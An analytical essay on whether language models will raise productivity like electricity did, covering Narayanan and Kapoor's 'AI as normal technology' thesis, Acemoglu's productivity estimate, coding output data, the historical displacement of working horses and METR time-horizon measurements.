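Many factory owners put off electrification because their old plants still worked, so supply alone does not explain the delay. For a firm today, the equivalent of the old plant is its old computer systems, procedures and job descriptions. A manager can scrap a procedure without demolishing anything, but may need the agreement of staff, customers and regulators. Unlike British manufacturers, firms adopting language models cannot copy a finished design, because nobody has one yet.

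Language models may even be harder to integrate than motors were. Putting a motor on each machine made production more predictable, because motors kept a steadier speed than belts, which slipped. Language-model agents are less predictable than the software and people they work alongside. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that developers are still working out how to build such an unreliable technology into products that people expect to behave consistently.

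### Whether a model can help with the redesign

Kishtainy's contrast between AI and steam applies to electricity too. A language model might suggest a better way to organise an office, which a motor can't do for the layout of a factory.

Devine's history offers some support for this idea, because expertise was scarce. Devine notes that unit drive raised productivity only when somebody applied it intelligently. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering work free of charge. The head of its sales department, Sarah Sheridan, used engineers to help sell the service. A small firm that can't afford a consultant could now get some of that help from a language model.

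But the same history shows that a lack of good advice wasn't the main obstacle. Some engineers were arguing for a motor on every tool, known as unit drive, in 1895. By 1904 most observers expected it to become standard for nearly all large tools and had described most of its advantages in print, but it didn't become the usual method until after the First World War. A brilliant adviser in 1904 would have told factory owners what many engineers already knew, and the owners would still have had working steam engines and lathes built for belts.

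A language model can write software as well as give advice, and much of the equipment an office needs is software. This could remove a delay that lasted decades for lathe makers. It would help less with the changes Narayanan emphasises, in hiring, training and law, where getting people to agree is the slow part.

This history can't predict when a new technology will raise productivity, and David never claimed it could. In a longer version of his argument, David (1989) granted that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally. Ten years later, David and Wright were firmer about those limits. They thought the history showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that productivity had to surge, or when it would. The course of productivity would depend on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

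Power companies found it easier to sell electric drive to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own power. If language models follow the same course, the largest gains should appear in new firms with no old procedures to scrap. National figures would then show little until those firms grow or older ones copy them.

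## "AI as normal technology" and the record of adoption and productivity

Narayanan's argument about drop-in replacements is part of a larger theory of how new technology reaches the economy, which he and Kapoor set out in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the process to take decades because, they argue, an improvement in a model has to pass through several slower stages before it changes what firms produce. Their theory is the most developed version of the general-purpose-technology reading, and data from the four years since ChatGPT's release are enough to check parts of it.

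### Four stages and what slows them

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divided the process into four stages, with programming as his example:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials with professionals | Unreliable models, and the work of fitting them to a job |
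| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning, and safety where errors are costly |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods have improved rapidly, but they doubt that more research always means faster progress. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and most now work on transformers despite the known weaknesses of that architecture. The essay cites a study of over a billion citations by Johan Chu and James Evans (one of the four proponents of the cultural reading), who found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers.

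Products take longer because a capable model is only one part of a useful product. Social media companies use fairly general machine-learning models to choose what people see, yet the surrounding software can have about a million lines of code. Tests of the model are also a poor measure of the product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions.

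Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Those prescriptions predicted sepsis very well in old records, but they were no use for warning a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the illness. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as setting insurance prices or assessing criminals' risk of reoffending. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

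Slow adoption also slows the earlier stages, because developers learn from use. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because the practice happened on public roads. Organisations also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, which a model may have to learn separately in each one.

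In the adaptation stage, firms reorganise around the technology, which took factories about forty years with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than people think, because both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when people use it.

### Whether self-improving AI would break the chain

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that all this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. They reasoned that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan weakened that claim in his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, by making an exception for recursive self-improvement, although he still thought that nothing a company achieves in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone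 out of work.

The concession is easy to miss, but it makes the forecast conditional. A reader who thinks recursive self-improvement is likely within a few years can accept everything Narayanan says about electricity and still not expect AI to take decades.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put recursive self-improvement two to ten years away. They also dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption, arguing that it looks only at the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool while its doctors consult ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. It also points out that AI companies face few barriers to using their own models for research, the use that matters most to its forecast.

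The example of the doctors weakens the claim that safety concerns keep AI out of important work. But a doctor asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan is only an early stage of adoption, because the hospital still has the same departments, staff and appointment times.

The AI Futures Project also denies that the speed limits are fixed. It notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and infers that self-driving cars took decades because the systems needed far more data than a person does. Future systems may need less. That seems right about learning, but regulators also want evidence that a car rarely kills anyone, and collecting it takes millions of miles of driving however quickly the car learned.

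### Spread across the economy

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's first criterion for a general-purpose technology is that many industries use it as an input. ChatGPT's user numbers are the usual evidence that large language models meet it. OpenAI counted 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, which is extremely fast growth for any product.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study that drew on OpenAI's own records, found that over 70% of messages were unrelated to work. In July 2025, 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each.

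Surveys of firms are closer to what the criterion requires. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI, and the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031. Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery rose from 25% to 53% between 1909 and 1919, so AI is spreading perhaps twice as fast. The comparison favors AI, because Devine measured how much of the machinery ran on electricity, whereas a firm counts as an AI user even if it uses a chatbot only for the occasional email. But technologies often spread faster in the middle of their course than at the start, so the 2031 projection may be too late.

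The share of work hours spent using AI gives a better idea of how intensively people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Because most used it infrequently, their use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, as the economists assumed, labour productivity rises by between 0.125% and 0.875%. A year later, they found that the share of hours had reached 5.7%.

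People disagree about whether generative AI has spread quickly by historical standards. It reached 40% of American adults within two years of going on general sale, while personal computers reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive while chatbots are cheap or free, and that the figures ignore how much people use either. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person uses Amazon for only a few minutes a week. It suggests that spending would be a better measure, and spending on AI is also growing very quickly. Either way, language models meet the first criterion better than steam did in 1800, when its main users were mines and cotton mills, though people's use of the models is still shallow.

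### Improvement and further invention

Language models clearly meet the second criterion, potential for technical improvement. Prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen several-fold a year, and the best models now solve problems far beyond their predecessors.

The third criterion, that the technology makes research in other industries more productive, is much harder to establish. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, was the first serious attempt to do so for language models. The second "GPTs" stands for general-purpose technologies. The researchers asked people and GPT-4 to judge which tasks in American jobs a language model could help someone do in half the time or less without a loss of quality. About 15% of tasks met that standard with the model alone, and between 47% and 56%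 did with software that others might build on it.

That gap was their evidence for the third criterion, since most of the potential depended on further invention. It showed that there was room for such inventions in 2023, but not that anyone would make them. Programmers have since built harnesses for coding agents. Developers then began to train models specifically to use tools, which made the harnesses more valuable. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory describes this kind of mutual reinforcement.

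Evidence on whether AI makes scientific research more productive is mixed. The most striking result came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student, which reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more new materials. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found that researchers who seemed to be using language models posted about a third more papers on one large preprint server and over 50% more on two others. The extra papers may not represent more discoveries. The study also found that polished prose was no longer a sign of good research.

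Mathematics is the best case so far. If the Riemann proof and even some of OpenAI's manuscripts yield methods that people can use, mathematicians will have become more productive by this criterion. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the results and nobody has to build anything.

In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021), the economists Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova argue that AI is a "large technical system", a term the historian Thomas Hughes used for electric power networks, rather than a general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology is a single component, such as a motor, that many industries put to their own uses. AI depends on several parts working together, including chips, algorithms and data. These parts improve at different rates, so growth depends on whichever lags behind, and a few large companies may coordinate the whole system.

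The paper came out before ChatGPT, and some of it has held up. Shortages of chips and electricity do hold back the companies that train models, and the same few companies build much of the system. But this argument doesn't really distinguish AI from electricity, which is both Hughes's main example of a large technical system and nearly everyone's example of a general-purpose technology. A customer who pays for a language model by the million tokens can ignore the system behind it, much as a factory owner could ignore the power station. The two categories seem to describe the same technology from the supplier's side and the customer's side.

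So language models meet the first two criteria, and there is reasonable but incomplete evidence for the third.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to total factor productivity over ten years. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors took their figure of 0.66% from this paper. The calculation uses a standard result in economics, that when an improvement affects only some tasks, the gain to the whole economy is approximately

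gain = (affected tasks as a share of the economy) × (average cost saving on those tasks)

For the first number, Acemoglu used the work of Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. A study of computer vision had found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks where it was possible. He multiplied the two shares to get 4.6%.

For the second number, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. One found time savings of 40% in professional writing, and the other found that customer-support agents resolved 14% more problems an hour, for an average of 27%. Since labour is only a little over half the cost of a typical task, the overall cost saving is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The comparable figure for steam at its peak was 0.21. Acemoglu thought 0.66% was probably too high because the experiments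 used tasks that are easy to learn and assess, so he lowered his estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

The formula is hard to argue with, but the result depends heavily on what goes into it. These are some alternatives:

| Tasks AI could affect | Share where it pays | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
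| 50% | 50% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 28.8% | 7.2% |

The last row is close to the result in *AI and Growth* (2024), where Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs from other studies. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. That would match what computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

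The 23% looks like the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. A firm that wanted a computer-vision system in those days usually had to pay for one to suit its own premises, while a language model comes ready-made and gets cheaper every year. The share of hours points the same way. Acemoglu allowed for AI to take on 4.6% of tasks within a decade, and workers were already using it for 5.7% of their hours in August 2025. (Using AI during an hour doesn't mean that it paid to do so, so the two aren't strictly comparable.)

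Bick and his colleagues also asked workers how much time AI saved them, and the answers came to about 1.6% of all working hours. With Acemoglu's ratio of labour to total costs, that converts to a total factor productivity gain of nearly 0.9%, which would put the economy past his ten-year limit in under three years.

People's estimates of how much time AI saves them are unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and later ones are much better, but people may well still misjudge the time they save. Time saved also isn't the same as output. A worker who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour on something less useful, or may wait for a colleague to read it.

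National statistics can't settle the matter yet. A gain of 0.9% spread over three years is 0.3 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation. Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American GDP growth was still average three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low, but the national figures don't contradict it.

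### More code, few more products

Programming is the best place to see why extra work may not become extra output, because programmers took up language models early and leave detailed records. He et al. found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that somebody normally reviews before accepting, were at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

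In their 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain this with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Someone has to decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver it, which means testing it, installing it and taking responsibility if it fails. AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to write the code. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan estimated that each of the three stages makes up roughly a third of the job.

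These proportions limit the gain in a predictable way. If s is the share of the job that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster it makes that share, then

output = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

relative to an output of 1 before. When s is a third and AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, output rises by 27%. Even if writing code took no time at all, output would rise by only 50%. The first result is remarkably close to the 30% increase in releases that Demirer and his co-authors measured, since 180% more activity is 2.8 times as much. Some of that must be luck. Narayanan's thirds are a rough guess, the 180% is the top of a range, and producing more code isn't quite the same as producing it faster. But the formula does show that a huge gain in coding and a modest gain in products can easily be true together.

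Saving time on writing code may also create work elsewhere. Narayanan told Mounk that deciding and delivering have, if anything, grown to take up the time saved. Reviewers have more code to read. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising the argument, adds that engineers still have to understand the whole system before they can decide, write or deliver anything. They may understand it less well if they didn't write the code themselves.

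In May 2026, for example, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, found further down in Google's own account that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines". Somebody had to decide what those lines should say, and Google didn't disclose how many attempts that took. It also didn't release the code, so nobody outside the company could judge whether the result was worth delivering or how much the agents had copied from the many student operating systems online.

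The weak response of downloads points to another limit, which the sandwich doesn't include. People have only so much time to try new apps. If developers release 30% more apps and the audience stays the same size, each new app gets less attention.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* suggests that something similar is happening in other kinds of business. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37%. This measure is too coarse to prove that AI isn't working, since a firm whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 5% counts the same in both years. Earnings can also stay flat while productivity rises, because competitors who all adopt the same tool may pass the savings on to their customers.

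Mounk asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether people will keep doing the deciding and delivering. A firm founded around AI might let agents test each other's code and choose which problems to work on. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better models alone won't be enough to automate these layers, because somebody has to be accountable. Accountability is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it doesn't require that person to spend two-thirds of the working week deciding and delivering. The director of a large company answers for the work of thousands of people but examines very little of it. If agents became reliable enough to treat in the same way, s would rise and the formula would allow far larger gains.

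### Whether any outcome would refute the thesis

A common complaint about "AI as normal technology" is that its thesis is compatible with any outcome. Slow progress would fit, and so would fast progress that doesn't change the economy, since diffusion takes time. Even a complete economic transformation would fit, since the thesis counts electricity as a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. Their central idea is that AI capabilities change nothing until they are turned into products and people use them. In their guide, they call this "a very weak claim" and say many readers find it almost tautological. They also told readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood it, since the idea is not a prediction of how good the next model will be.

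The chain is close to a truism, but the claim that it will take decades is not, and it could prove wrong. If total factor productivity growth in the United States rose by several percentage points a year before 2030 and stayed there, no one could reasonably say that AI was following the path of electricity, where the comparable surge came about forty years after the first motors. Slow growth until then would be only weak evidence for the normal-technology view, because those who expect recursive self-improvement also expect slow growth before it arrives.

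Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that don't depend on diffusion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction can be tested fairly against election results. The persuasion prediction is more open to argument. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which a model persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. By that standard, a model could raise more money than any human fundraiser without refuting the prediction. They also admit that they haven't settled how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience.

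### Normal for the economy, abnormal for security

Derek Thompson, a journalist who writes about economics and technology, calls the essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI. He accepts what it says about growth and jobs but disagrees about AI's dangers. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AI is abnormal because its risks emerge without warning, even to its developers, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling some products.

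Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), concedes that the economic argument rests on slow diffusion, which offers no protection from misuse because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case for calm about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software random inputs until it breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone can download them, they became one of defenders' main tools. Defenders also know their own systems better than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund this kind of defence, for instance by testing the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for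 synthetic DNA. They compare restricting models to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons without having uranium to control. They estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best, so a ban would bring only months of delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the transition from older tools was painful. In 2000, for example, a 15-year-old brought down several of the biggest websites in the world. They expect under-defended institutions to be at risk again, and they admit that the US government is bad at the patient, scattered work their plan requires. A delay of months may therefore be valuable, because defenders could use it to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept voluntary testing before release for this reason, so their position is closer to Thompson's than one would expect from the argument over the word "normal".

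### The word "normal"

People with opposite views of AI dislike the word "normal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that it is far too mild. Its author cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI systems, and does not consider that future normal. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but they thought it would not make their point against people who treat AI as an exception.

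In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, objects that calling AI "normal" amounts to telling people to give in. She grants that the phrase was meant to counter talk of superintelligence. But she argues that people who call AI the latest in a long line of technologies are telling a story in which science always moves towards progress and everyone else has to adjust. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American factories after the Second World War. Noble wrote that engineers are not neutral agents of progress, because they shape machines to suit the companies and government agencies they depend on.

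Watters is wrong to describe Narayanan and Kapoor as calling AI "mundane". They have repeatedly said they don't mean this, and she concedes that her reading may be ungenerous. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own course. Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers in Seoul that they should set clear limits on what AI does in their work, because a profession that simply gave way to AI would provoke an even stronger political backlash.

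Her criticism applies more strongly to their advice to governments. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan recommends promoting the diffusion of AI and paying for things that support it, such as training and open data. He warns against hasty adoption, but his advice still treats adoption as the goal and is mainly about how to do it well. It offers little help to a school deciding whether to use language models at all. The example of the electrified factory doesn't help with that question either, because the workers had very little say over whether motors were installed.

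## The working horse, and whether AI replaces human labour

Electric motors changed what factory workers did, but factories still needed workers. Machines did, however, make working horses almost completely unnecessary, and people who expect AI to do the same to human labour often cite this example. The comparison is easier to check than most because governments counted horses.

### More railways, more horses

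The number of working horses rose for most of the steam age. According to historians' figures on the Victorian Web, a site about nineteenth-century Britain, London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, while the United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910.

Railways did take one kind of work away from horses, pulling coaches between cities. In early 1830, 29 horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833, after the railway had opened, only one did. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this example and explains why the coach horses' loss wasn't typical. Trains only ran between stations, so horses had to pull everything the rest of the way, and cheap long-distance transport meant there was far more to pull. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between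 1851 and 1901.

The historian F. M. L. Thompson wrote that without carts and carriages the railways would have been "like stranded whales". *Horse drawn society* (richardjohnbr, 2008) quotes him and shows how the railways' need for horses raised prices. In 1872 the London and South Western Railway paid £54 17s for a type of horse that had cost it £44 10s five years earlier, a rise of 23%. The number of farm horses also rose, from 940,000 in 1871 to 1.09 million in 1901, before falling to 784,000 by 1931, according to agricultural census figures on Vision of Britain.

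A machine that takes over one task can raise demand for the same worker at the next task. Someone who predicted in 1830 that engines would put horses out of work would have been wrong until about 1910.

### How fast the horses went

The internal combustion engine finally replaced horses, starting in towns. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of how the tractor spread, estimates that the number of horses and mules kept outside farms, mostly in cities and mines, fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925, a drop of 89% in fifteen years. The official count in USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), which leaves out mules, rose from 2.9 million off-farm horses in 1900 to 3.2 million in 1910, then fell to 1.7 million in 1920.

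Farm animals lasted much longer. The first column of figures below is from USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products*, and the other two are from Olmstead and Rhode:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million | – | – |
| 1870 | 8.3 million | – | – |
| 1900 | 21.6 million | – | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
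| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% (1960) |

Yearly estimates put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918.

Early tractors were huge machines modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The Farmall of 1924 was the first that could do both, and rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling as well. Even in 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

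Olmstead and Rhode think the slow decline of the working horse makes early tractors look worse than they were. A farmer who owned healthy horses had a reason to keep using them until they wore out. As other farmers switched to tractors, the prices of horses and feed fell, which made farming with horses cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

Farmers reduced the number of horses mostly by not replacing them. In January 1920, American farms had 1.33 million horses aged between one and two but only 1.20 million under a year old, so breeding was already falling while the total was near its peak. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) found that the number of animals slaughtered in inspected plants equalled only 6% of the yearly drop in numbers in 1940, but nearly half by 1956. Two-thirds of the farms still using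 work animals in 1956 used them for fewer than ten days a year, so the population figures understate how far the use of work animals had declined.

### Leontief's prediction and Jones's

The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison with human workers famous. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had in farming. He had argued a year earlier that older machines replaced human muscle, while computers were starting to replace the functions of the human nervous system, in services as well as in factories (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Automation and job loss leontief in 1982*, 2016). Workers who lost factory jobs to machines had usually found work that needed a mind, and Leontief thought computers would take over that work too.

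American unemployment was above 10% when he wrote, and had been rising from one recession to the next. That trend then ended, and unemployment has generally been far lower since. Median wages, adjusted for inflation, haven't fallen. Most economists concluded that the comparison was bad, although his prediction can't be conclusively disproved because he gave no date for it.

Andy Jones, one of the first researchers Anthropic hired, revived the comparison with horses for language models in a short talk in the summer of 2025. He argues in *Horses*, the published version, that machines improve steadily but suddenly overtake whoever they replace. He says engines got 20% better every decade for two centuries without affecting horses, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

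The first figure is about right, judging by Crafts's data on how much coal steam engines burned. The second is wrong. The number of farm horses and mules fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, and took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by 88%. Jones also says that 93% of the 25 million horses of 1920 (a figure that includes over 5 million mules) had gone "not very long after". That would leave 1.75 million, fewer than in any official count up to 1959. The number of animals off farms did fall by roughly his 90% within two decades, but that decline began around 1910.

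A bigger problem for the argument is that Jones treats all engines as one line on a chart. Steam engines improved for two centuries without replacing the farm horse. Another kind of engine did that, after two decades of redesign to make it suit farm work. Chess, his other example, fits better, because there a single measure of strength did climb through the human range. Chess ratings work so that

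expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

which means that a player who scores 90% leads by 382 points. Jones says computers gained 50 points a year, and that grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games to losing 90% in ten years. That swing is 763 points, so at his rate it would take fifteen years. Fifteen years is still quick for a skill that people spend a lifetime on.

Jones's most interesting evidence comes from his own job. In 2024 he and other experienced staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Claude began answering some of them that December, and six months later Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, by his estimate at a thousandth of what he cost. Cheap answers had led people to ask far more questions, much as cheap railway transport had produced more freight, but this time Claude did the extra work.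 Jones adds that answering questions was only part of his job, and he was still employed when he gave the talk.

### What people have that horses lacked

Unlike horses, people can own assets, so they could still have an income if their labour lost its value. If AI did all paid work, the income would go to whoever owned the computers, which could include anyone with a pension fund. But many workers own very little. In his Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan mentioned people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless, to avoid joining a "permanent underclass". He thinks this is a mistake because, if AI turns out to amplify what people can do, they will have missed the best years for learning to work with it.

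Unlike horses, people can also vote to tax the owners of machines and share out the money, or to reserve some decisions for humans by law. Narayanan told Mounk that ordinary policies such as retraining can work if the change takes decades, and he strongly opposes the view of some technology leaders that only something like a universal basic income would be enough. It is less certain that voters would keep their power in an economy that no longer needed their work, which matters for the view of language models as a successor species as well as for jobs.

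Some work requires a person, as racing requires a horse. Olmstead and Rhode report that the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, nearly all of them for recreation. That was more than in 1960 but about a fifth of the number in 1910, though the human population had roughly tripled since 1910. People will probably always pay to watch other people play football, and many will want a human nurse. It isn't clear that such work could employ everyone, and the customers would need a source of income.

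The best reply to the comparison with horses is probably that people can change jobs. Tractors replaced farm workers as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours of labour a year, equal to about 1.7 million full-time workers, or a quarter of everyone then employed on farms. Steckel and White put the number of people working on American farms at 13 million in 1910 and about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled. The workers who left, or their children, moved to factories and offices, but plough horses could not move to jobs in town because lorries had already taken over that work.

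The argument that displaced workers can move to new jobs assumes that each machine can do only a narrow range of work. A tractor could replace a farmer's son in the field, but it couldn't do the job he then took in an insurance office. If an AI system could learn the new job as quickly as the displaced worker and do it for less, changing jobs wouldn't help.

### Why a better machine can leave room for people

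Many economists doubt that even this would end employment, because of comparative advantage. A worker who is worse at every task can still be worth hiring for the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who argued in 2015 that comparative advantage would leave most workers with useful things to do, however capable machines became.

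Suppose a firm has one AI system and needs to draft contracts, which are worth $100 each, and answer customers' complaints. In an hour, each can do this much of one task or the other:

| | Contracts | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 20 |
| Person | 0.1 | 2 |

The AI system is a hundred times faster than a person at drafting contracts and ten times faster at handling complaints. Suppose computing power is limited, and more contracts are waiting than the system can draft. The system takes six minutes to handle two complaints, and in that time it could draft a contract worth $100. If a person spends an hour handling those complaints instead, the system can draft the contract. The firm therefore gains by employing that person at any wage below $100 an hour, even though the system is better at both jobs.

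The limit on computing power does all the work here. If the firm can rent as many extra systems as it likes for $2 an hour each, it never has to take one off contracts. Two complaints then cost a tenth of an hour of computing, or 20 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that to answer them. In general, for any task that both can do,

highest wage = price of an hour of computing × (person's output per hour ÷ AI system's output per hour)

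An hour of computing was worth $1,000 in the first case, because it could earn that much from contracts, and $2 in the second. The person had the same comparative advantage in both cases, but in the second it was no longer worth a living wage.

A low running cost isn't enough to produce the second case. If a system costs $2 an hour to run but chips are scarce, firms will bid up the rent until it matches what the system can earn. Scarcity stops protecting wages when suppliers can keep adding machines at a low cost until the rent falls to that cost. Today's situation is somewhere in between, because chips and electricity are in short supply but the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. The formula implies that the ceiling on wages falls with that price in any task a language model can do completely.

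The same thing happened to the horse. In the LessWrong post's example, a farmer with three acres to plough can use the horse for one of them and free the tractor to haul a little more freight. If the extra freight earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse. Horses were expensive to keep because each one ate the crop from about three acres. Feed got cheaper as tractors spread, but stabling, vets and the farmer's time did not, or not by enough to make the horse worth keeping. People could face a similar problem if AI made manufactured goods nearly free while housing stayed expensive.

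People also use tools, and better tools raise wages. In a comment under the post, its author modelled investors choosing between equipment for people and machines that work alone. If equipment accounts for a third of the cost of human work, wages hold steady only if the technology that helps people improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the first improves by 1.5% a year and the second by 10%, wages fall by nearly 3% a year, because investors gradually stop buying tools for people. The author called it a toy model, and nobody knows the two rates, but it shows that wages can fall even as people become more productive.

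All of this concerns work that a machine can do completely. If a task still needs a person for some step, cheaper computing makes that person more valuable, just as railways made cart horses more valuable. Whether AI replaces human labour therefore depends largely on how much of a job language models can do by themselves.

### Tests on longer and paid work

METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

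chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it regards anything above that as unreliable with its present tasks. METR needs enough tasks that a model often fails to find the point where it fails half the time, but very few of its tasks would take a person more than two working days. Past that length, the estimate depends largely on a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

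METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every three to four months since 2024. But a 50% success rate is too low for jobs such as accounting, and the horizon for a high success rate is much shorter. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much office work doesn't.

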